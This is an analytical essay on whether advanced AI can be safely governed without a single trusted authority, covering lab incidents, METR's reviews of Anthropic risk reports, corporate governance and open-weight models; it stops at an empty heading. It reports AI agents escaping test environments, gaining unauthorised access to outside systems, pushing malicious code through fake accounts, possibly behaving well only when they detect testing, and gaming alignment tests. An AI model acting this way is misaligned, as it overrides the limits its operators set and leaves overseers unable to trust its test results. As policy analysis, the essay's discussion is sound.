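# No Adults in the Room: Whether Advanced AI Can Be Governed Without a Single Trusted Authority

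## What "no adults in the room" claims about AI

"No adults in the room" expresses the worry that nobody both understands the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) well enough and has enough power to deal with them. A handful of companies are building systems that some of their own staff describe as a threat to human life, and governments have moved more slowly than the technology. People in the companies say that only governments can slow the work down, while people in government often assume that the companies know what they are doing, and if both are mistaken, nobody is in charge.

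The phrase "adults in the room" predates the worry about AI. In a 2017 segment of the American radio programme On the Media, *Beware the "Adults in the Room"*, the writer James Mann recalled how Washington used it in the 1990s. The supposed adults were Treasury secretaries who put trade with China ahead of human rights and said opponents such as Nancy Pelosi needed adult supervision. Mann said the word "adult" usually meant "mainstream views or even just the people I agree with." By 2017 it referred to temperament, and reporters applied it to four officials whom they expected to restrain President Trump. Mann complained that the compliment protected these men from scrutiny, because reporters paid less attention to what they believed and to how little most of them knew about China.

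In AI policy, too, people can use "adult" to mean different things. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) calls for "adult" governance, by which it means that legislators should leave most uses of AI alone and intervene only against proven risks at the frontier. Someone who wanted a worldwide halt could just as fairly call that the adult position. The worry therefore has to be justified without relying on the word.

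### The companies and the dangers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The law has begun to distinguish such companies by size. Frazier notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the developers' stated goal as AI general enough to do anything a human can do, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at everything.

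Anthropic has said that it is building a technology it thinks may be one of the most dangerous in history. In a passage that Frazier quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do reliably what its operators intend. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, explains why it gets harder as models improve. Developers train today's models largely on human judgements of their output, rewarding the good and discouraging the bad. Suppose a much stronger model, helping to run a business, proposes a long series of actions and a large amount of code. If no person can follow the plan well enough to tell whether it would break the law, no person can rate it reliably, and the training method no longer works.

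Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. In misuse, the system works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists recent cases of both. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons development. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

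The last term is recursive self-improvement, which Teslo (2026) describes in *Handing over humanity* as AI systems learning to improve themselves, with each generation building the next. This would leave less time to notice and correct a mistake.

The people closest to the work say things odd enough to explain why the idiom caught on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He did not fault the company's effort, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one. Axios also quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States could not pause because China would not.

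### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry looks like this.

1. No actor understands the risks well enough.
2. No actor has enough control over AI development.
3. No actor that might gain both would deserve to be trusted with them.
4. Safety needs a single actor with all three: understanding, control and trustworthiness.
5. Therefore nobody is steering AI development safely.

An "actor" may be a person, company, government or international body. Understanding means being able to foresee, detect and correct dangerous behaviour or uses of AI well enough to decide when to go ahead. In premise 2, control means being able to bind every frontier developer to a decision, since a rule that binds only one company leaves its rivals free.

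Given premise 4, any one of the first three premises is enough for the conclusion. To refute the argument on its own terms, an opponent has to identify a single actor with all three qualities. A brilliant laboratory and a separate, powerful ministry would not be enough. The conclusion is fairly modest, since it concerns steering and does not predict disaster. Things might still go well without anyone ensuring it, because alignment turns out to be easy or progress stalls.

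The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the easiest to overlook. Many dangerous activities are tolerably safe without any such actor. In commercial aviation, manufacturers know the aircraft, national authorities can ground it, and independent investigators examine crashes. Few passengers would want any one of them in sole charge. An arrangement for AI might likewise combine outside testers who understand one class of danger, a regulator who can block a release in one country, courts that can overrule the regulator, and agreements between governments to cover the rest. Premises 1 to 3 would still be true of every body on that list, but the conclusion would no longer follow.

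Rejecting premise 4 shows only that governance without a single trusted authority is possible in principle. It leaves open whether anyone has built such a system or could build one in time. If no group of people, however well organised, knows how to align a superintelligence, dividing authority among them will not supply that knowledge. They might still know enough to refuse to build one, which takes much less understanding than building one safely.

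### Earlier versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a general account of the problem in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book that MIRI (2017) announced as a work on "civilizational dysfunction". Its main example is an intravenous feed for newborns, made with soybean oil, that Yudkowsky argued was causing liver damage and deaths while a better formula existed. He found no villain in this case, and he sorted the causes of such failures into three kinds. The people who decide may gain little by doing what would help others. Someone with vital information may be unable to convince the decision-maker that it is true. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that all would be better off leaving together, but that nobody gains by leaving alone.

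Four years later he applied a much bleaker view to AI, in a mostly anonymous question-and-answer session that MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). A guest asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, and he said technical. He thought a few cooperating projects could not stop another group from building AGI three months or two years after them. Stopping that group would take a very powerful AI, which he thought nobody could align in the time available. The guest objected that this sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could simply agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that Earth would never cooperate to that degree, and that the problem was technical relative to any plausible level of cooperation.

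He used the idiom when considering how to hold back the next competitor. Perhaps, he suggested, national security officials could be "grownups in the room" and explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch, though he was not sure he believed this could be done. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to reach AGI first, someone else to follow a year later, and then a growing number of companies and intelligence agencies, until one of them ran a dangerous system at full power. The predicted order is out of date, but the problem remains whoever the developers are, because each new one also has to hold back.

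One reader of the transcript in effect argued against premise 4, writing that civilisation consists of "groups of people monitoring other groups of people" and that several AI systems with different loyalties might watch one another in the same way. Another reader replied with the example of the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small and quarrelsome force won by recruiting local allies, while those who called for a common front against the invaders remained a minority. Both readers had a point, because mutual monitoring works when the watchers can recognise the main threat, and in some historical cases they did not.

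In a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky put more stress on ordinary commercial life. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a story in which companies test their models, train against the misbehaviour they find, and see the number of incidents fall. One character takes the decline as evidence of safety, but a colleague points out that incidents would also fall if the models had learned not to get caught. When the colleague warns of disaster, the first character replies that the disaster to prevent is a competitor reaching the market sooner. Karnofsky uses the story to illustrate the danger and leaves the evidence to other posts, so it explains how premise 1 could be true but doesn't establish that it is true.

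Aschenbrenner estimated that about 300 people were working on alignment, against perhaps 100,000 researchers making AI more capable. At OpenAI he counted roughly seven people on the team for aligning superhuman systems, in a company of about 400. "There's no secret elite SEAL team coming to save the day," he wrote. The figures were rough even in 2023 (he extrapolated the 100,000 from attendance at a single conference), and they measure effort, which is a loose guide to understanding. Aschenbrenner himself found them hopeful. He argued that so few people had tried to solve the problem that their lack of success was almost no evidence that it was insoluble, and that society might wake up to it as abruptly as America did to covid in early 2020. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Aschenbrenner seemed at least as confused about where the difficulties lay as the researchers he was criticising.

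### The adult as a planning device

The post that comes closest to the phrase "no adults in the room" is *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* (Hadshar, 2025). Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, where she had earlier co-written a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the post, she asks readers to imagine that sane and competent people, of the sort that children take adults to be, are managing the arrival of advanced AI, and she asks what those people would have found out beforehand. She does not argue that no such people exist.

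She likes the device partly for its effect on her own mood. Imagined adults are calm and do not need to be heroes, and thinking about them helps her get round her fear and her wish to contribute personally. Her first answers, which she presents as a rough pass, come to five questions:

- What selection effects, good and bad, are likely to act on AI systems and on people? Her adults would want to know where things tend to drift, and would put less trust in detailed predictions.
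- How are other people likely to behave during the transition? Would the US government panic, for instance, or China carry out a threat? The adults would have talked to the people concerned.
- Which actions are hard to reverse? They would mostly avoid these, and take one soberly when it was needed to prevent a worse harm.
- When is a leap of faith the right move? One of her examples is slowing down in the belief that others will follow, a bolder step than urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, as Axios reported AI executives doing in September 2026.
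- Which questions can people safely leave to AI systems, and which must they answer by their own reasoning?

Most of the list concerns judgement about people and timing, and it does not include how to align a powerful model. This suggests that "understanding the risks" covers much more than computer science. Hadshar sets aside what the adults would do, though she calls that very important. One commenter answered that adults would not build a possible replacement for the human race until they were as sure as they could be of doing it right. The commenter then admitted that this advice came too late, and asked what adults should do in a world already racing.

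### What the claim does not require

The "no adults in the room" argument does not depend on the people in charge being stupid, though some people use the phrase as an insult. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He was reporting an unsolved problem, and a more intelligent chief scientist might have reported the same.

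The argument also doesn't need them to be wicked. Karnofsky's characters mean well throughout. There are grounds for suspicion, and Axios quoted the New York legislator Alex Bores on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. But the test in premise 3 is whether someone would be safe to trust with power over the whole field. That is a stricter test than honesty, and a decent person might well fail it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, objects for a related reason to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to protect humanity from it.

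The claim that coordination is impossible is stronger than Premise 2, which only describes who has control now. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) describes the excuses actors make: companies point to the government, the government points to the market, and both point to China. Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, calls this powerlessness an illusion, since governments could require safety tests before release and companies could agree to slow down. He is right that each of these actors has some control and leaves part of it unused, but it does not follow that any of them could bind all the others. Even Yudkowsky, in a preface to the 2021 transcript, accepted a colleague's warning that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. *Workable Plans Will Involve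 Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online supplement to his later book with Nate Soares, cautions governments against plans that depend on the consent of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and says that he lacks the power to save the world anyway.

Two imaginary people help clarify the claim. The first is an engineer at a frontier developer who has correctly concluded that the company's next model will deceive its operators. She can warn her managers, publish her findings, or resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. She understands the danger but cannot prevent it, because the work will continue at her company if her managers ignore her and at a rival if they listen.

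The second is a ruler who can order any data centre on Earth to shut down but knows nothing about machine learning. Three companies assure him that their models are safe, and a critic tells him that one of them is not. He can act on either view but has no way to judge which is right. Karnofsky borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with "no trusted adult" as a guide inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Of the many applicants, some are honest, some are flatterers and some are thieves. Cotra's applicants stand for AI systems, but a ruler choosing among human advisers faces a similar problem.

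The obvious remedy is to introduce the engineer to the ruler. If they can do together what neither could do alone, premise 4 is false. But the ruler must be able to tell the engineer apart from everyone else who claims to know, and he must use his power well once she has told him. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes policymakers as taking a short cut without noticing, by trusting whoever builds the systems. It says they assume that the builders must know how to control what they build, when the companies do not even claim to.

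## Does anyone understand the risks well enough?

Perhaps no engineer yet knows enough to conclude correctly that her company's next model will deceive its operators. Understanding this kind of danger has three parts. Foreseeing it means knowing, before a system exists, what could go wrong and roughly when. Detecting it means examining a particular model and telling whether the danger is there. Correcting it means changing the model or its operating conditions until the danger is gone, and being able to confirm this.

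In medicine, doctors often have some of these abilities without the others. A doctor may foresee that a new drug could damage the liver, and detect the damage with a blood test, yet have no remedy except to stop the drug. An AI company might have all three abilities for the models it sells now and none of them for the models it hopes to build in two years. Premise 1 is mainly about the later models, because somebody still has to make the decisions about them.

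### The incidents of 2026

People at the AI companies saw the general outline of the danger early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was already clear in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. He says the company was much less sure what form the risks would take, how to test for them and how they would play out in practice.

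In the summer of 2026 those details caught out two of the leading developers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes by OpenAI's agents to May, the attacks on other companies to July, and OpenAI's first public account to the end of July. They add that in August an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, showed that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. The three campaign against building superintelligence, and their account reflects that, but the dates do not depend on their opinions.

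Anthropic published more about its own lapses. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Staff found three of them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), and the company announced those three cases on 30 July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, which dated from January. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

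In the same month, Anthropic also discovered that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's disclosures for people who work in computer security.

Careless testing could explain much of this. A company might understand its models very well and still set up a test badly, and a set-up mistake did lie behind all four of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic at first relied on that explanation, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A faulty set-up explains what a model was able to reach, but not what it did once it got there, which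 the developers had to go back and study.

Developers also try to prepare for dangers by naming in advance the level of ability at which each would become serious, and setting a lower level as a warning. Anthropic has such a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models the company had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. This was hard to judge partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models did so well that the scores no longer showed how much better one was than another.

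METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Even so, the assessment reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, and it may well be right. But the redactions also mean that the few people who can check METR's judgement are mostly at Anthropic, the company it was assessing.

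### What METR made of Anthropic's case for low risk

To show that a model is safe enough, a company has to argue from evidence about that model. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed public attempts. Its section on misalignment is structured like a legal case, with numbered claims meant to support one another.

Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm. It also considers a model very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. The evidence for this last claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, a study of how the company trained these models, and tests of how they behave.

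Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the milder forms of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the severe and unnoticed form. Its case therefore depends heavily on that form being absent, and the company acknowledges several ways it might be wrong about this. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

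The overall risk rating has risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic's rating was "low", although the company thought the evidence could still support "very low".

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the access that Anthropic has since promised to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

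Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

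Limited capability is a good reason for calm, but every frontier developer is working to make its models more capable. If alignment training were what made the models safe, a developer could hope to use the same method on the next model. A safety judgment based on what a model cannot do has to be repeated for each new model, with tests that may already be too easy for the newest ones.

METR had reached mixed verdicts of this kind before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the report mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to notice signs that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices those signs, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR's confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

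Two months later METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unhelpful, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the claim because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

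In each of these reviews, competent outsiders looked for reasons to think the risk was high and found none, and Anthropic invited the scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment METR ran with four companies, so outsiders also know something about Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR was reassured in the spring partly because nothing terrible had happened after release, and nobody can have that evidence when deciding whether to release.

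### Did the training work?

If a developer trains against a bad behaviour and sees less of it in the next model, that model may only have learned not to get caught, as in Karnofsky's story. In October 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced that possibility with real models.

Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved during one of AISI's security tests in July, and Anthropic and AISI analysed the case separately, using different methods. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

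Both explanations fit the measurements. If the training worked, Anthropic has a method worth repeating. If the models recognised the test, the problem remains and Anthropic has lost a way to detect it. Telling the two apart would take either a test that a model cannot distinguish from real work, which becomes harder to build as models improve, or a reliable way to read a model's reasons from its internal workings.

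Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks the difficulty is general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that companies publish scores on various alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether their training has just taught the models to game those tests. She calls the science of loss of control "nascent", and says even that is generous. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims on the subject are too vague to confirm or refute, so she wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying those claims and more effort producing evidence.

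The more optimistic view is that today's models are mostly all right. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future models. He thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would want was close, and said he would probably pick Claude. He wrote that in November 2025, before the incidents of the following summer, which make his judgment look a little generous. They do not refute it, since a few serious cases among hundreds of millions of transcripts are compatible with models that behave well nearly all the time.

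Slowing down is one remedy developers have that doesn't require a theory. Cotra notes that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This gives their researchers more time, but they still have to work out how to use it.

### What governments can find out for themselves

A government that cannot examine a model has to take the company's word for what is in it. Three public bodies exist largely to avoid this. Britain's AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it employed about 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and started with much less money. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. The European Commission's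 AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they include lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers, and they also have a statute to administer.

The bodies also differ in how they get access to models. The British and American ones have tested unreleased models under agreements with the companies. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a legal right to demand information and evaluate models, though the office's best-known work so far is a code of practice for developers, published in July 2025.

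The institutes have published findings that a minister could use. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In December AISI reported that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried. It also reported progress. The testers needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

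These results mostly concern misuse and security, where an expert can attack a system and see whether the attack works. Loss of control is harder to test this way, and AISI's work on Mythos 5 shows how far a government laboratory has got. The trouble occurred between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was running a test, so it was already looking in the right place. It published its first report on 4 August, much faster than either company had reported its own incidents. AISI also had to admit that some of its test instructions contained errors. By the time it published its full analysis in October, there were already newer models to compare with Mythos 5.

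Amodei's main complaint about government is that it moves too slowly. He compares the meeting of AI and politics to the scene in The Lord of the Rings in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise, slow tree who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He thought even the early steps governments were taking were at least a year behind.

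Amodei attributes this to the Collingridge dilemma rather than to laziness. The dilemma is that people can seldom anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that a law written in 2023 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks, which is why Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. This argument is convenient for the head of a company that such laws would bind, although he now asks for compulsory testing and for government power to block a release. If, as he implies, even the people building the systems could not have told legislators what to prohibit, it is hard to blame legislators for not knowing.

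### How far the experts disagree

The nearest thing to a collective view of the science is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February. It is the second in a series requested by the countries that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The experts had full discretion over the content.

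The specialists concluded that existing safety practices cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. They also described an "evaluation gap". Some of the usual tests do not reliably show how a system will behave in real use, because the test material had leaked into the training data or the tasks were too narrow, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. A large and varied group of specialists therefore agrees at least that the current tests are poor.

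Researchers disagree about how badly things could end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI are far more pessimistic, and say that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

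Individual experts' views can also be hard to determine. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. They also quote him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. He may not have contradicted himself, since the first remark is framed as advice and the second as his own opinion. But a minister who heard only the first would think the risk much lower than one who heard only the second.

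A spread like this shows ignorance in a fairly strict sense, not just uncertainty. Weather forecasters are uncertain about tomorrow, but they mostly agree on the odds, and over a few hundred days anyone can check whether it rains on about a third of the days when they give a one-in-three chance. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction that way. When one specialist says 1 per cent and another says 90, at most one of them is close to the right answer, and even if one has reasoned perfectly, the field has no accepted procedure for finding out which.

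Part of the problem is also plain ignorance. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their objections to them. The answers fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The sample is small, and lack of worry could be the cause of the unfamiliarity, since people who think a worry is silly rarely read up on it. Still, the survey suggests that many experts who disagree about the risks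 are not considering the same arguments.

The disagreement also narrows considerably on near-term questions. METR and Anthropic both thought that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Hubinger and MIRI disagree about many things, but both say that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. There is no agreed account of the path from the July 2026 models to superintelligence, including how long it will take and what the warning signs will be.

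### Learning from explosions

People use many dangerous technologies without fully understanding them. Steam engines worked for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat to explain them, and surgeons have long relied on anaesthetics whose action in the brain is still disputed. Engineers and doctors got by on experience, inspection and rules of thumb. If that was good enough for them, demanding a complete science of alignment before anyone proceeds seems to hold AI to a standard that no useful technology has ever met. Hubinger's post reproduces a chart by Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, that shows the possible difficulty of AI safety on a scale from trivial to impossible, with "steam engine" marked near the easy end.

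People learned to make boilers safe by studying the ones that exploded. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules within about two years, and American mechanical engineers followed with a national code in the next decade. There had been many earlier explosions. Each was terrible for the people nearby, but it left wreckage to examine and plenty of survivors to examine it. New boilers were also much like the ones that had failed, so the lessons still applied.

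When a first failure might have been disastrous, people usually wanted a theory beforehand. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. They measured its activity as they added each layer and could predict which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining, but no one in AI can make an equivalent prediction.

For present systems, the boiler method seems to be partly working. The incidents of 2026 were survivable, and people learned from them. AISI cut off internet access in tests of the kind that had gone wrong, Anthropic searched its records far more widely than before, and two companies slowed part of their training. These responses suggest that developers understand at least something about their current models.

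Learning from failure is less promising for future AI models. A boiler doesn't perform better because it is being inspected, but AISI could not rule out that the newest models behave better when they are being tested. Boiler makers can also list how next year's boiler will differ from this year's, whereas Anthropic itself warns that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Most importantly, the method works only if even the worst failure leaves someone able to learn from it.

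Amodei accepts a version of this. He compares present models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people but are things regulators know how to handle. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponisable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon. He would then want stricter measures, but he does not want governments to act before the evidence supports them. That policy is sensible if somebody can tell when the change has happened. In November 2026, METR still thought the July models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set to give early warning, and the evaluators who had gone inside the company to check could not be sure.

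## Does anyone have enough control?

Even if METR's evaluators had been sure that Anthropic's models had crossed the warning threshold, somebody would still have needed the power to act. That power comes at four levels: stopping one model, one company, all the developers in one country, or all the developers in the world. Premise 2 is about the fourth level, but anyone who hopes to stop development worldwide has to work through the other three.

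### A single model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it, restrict who uses it or switch it off. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, put the average lag in the first five months of 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many tests. The lag is a little longer in hacking, where Britain's AISI found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October Epoch AI found a similar lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's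 *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, also reports that GLM-5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

A leading company therefore controls a dangerous ability of this kind for about half a year. After that, its caution makes little difference to what a criminal can download.

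### Inside the companies

The obvious person to stop a whole company is its chief executive, but in November 2023 OpenAI's chief executive answered to a board. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss him without consulting investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

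This was a messy test of a safety board. The directors gave the public almost no explanation, many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale, and nobody has shown that the dispute was about stopping a training run. But the board could not hold the company together without Altman, even though it had the legal right to dismiss him, and the staff and Microsoft could have made the same threat in a dispute about safety.

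In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. A safety committee of the foundation can also order the company to hold back a model. These are strong formal powers, but the two boards began with nearly the same members, including Altman. The committee's clearest power is over releases, and a model that speeds up AI research could become dangerous inside the company before anyone proposes to release it. Management initially decides whether to halt a training run.

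At Anthropic, the outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove some of the directors, a share that the company designed to grow into a majority. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but they have not publicly tried to remove a chief executive. They cannot directly order a halt to training, so they would have to persuade or replace the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can also rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. That provision may come to matter more because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

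Meta and SpaceX have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but casts roughly 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending the extra votes, and he has outvoted them each time. Elon Musk likewise holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Either man could order his company to stop its training runs, but nobody inside the company could force him to do so.

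AI companies can halt development when the people running them want to. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 OpenAI was pausing development of some models while it worked through possible misalignment, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. But no board or trust is publicly known to have stopped a training run that a chief executive wanted to continue, and the one board that directly challenged its chief executive lost.

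For anyone worried about a reckless founder, founder control is probably worse than a trust, but it does settle who is in charge. If Musk became convinced that training had to stop, SpaceX would stop, whereas Altman or Amodei might have to explain himself to directors and large investors. Any of the four would risk losing his best researchers to a competitor.

### Who is near the frontier

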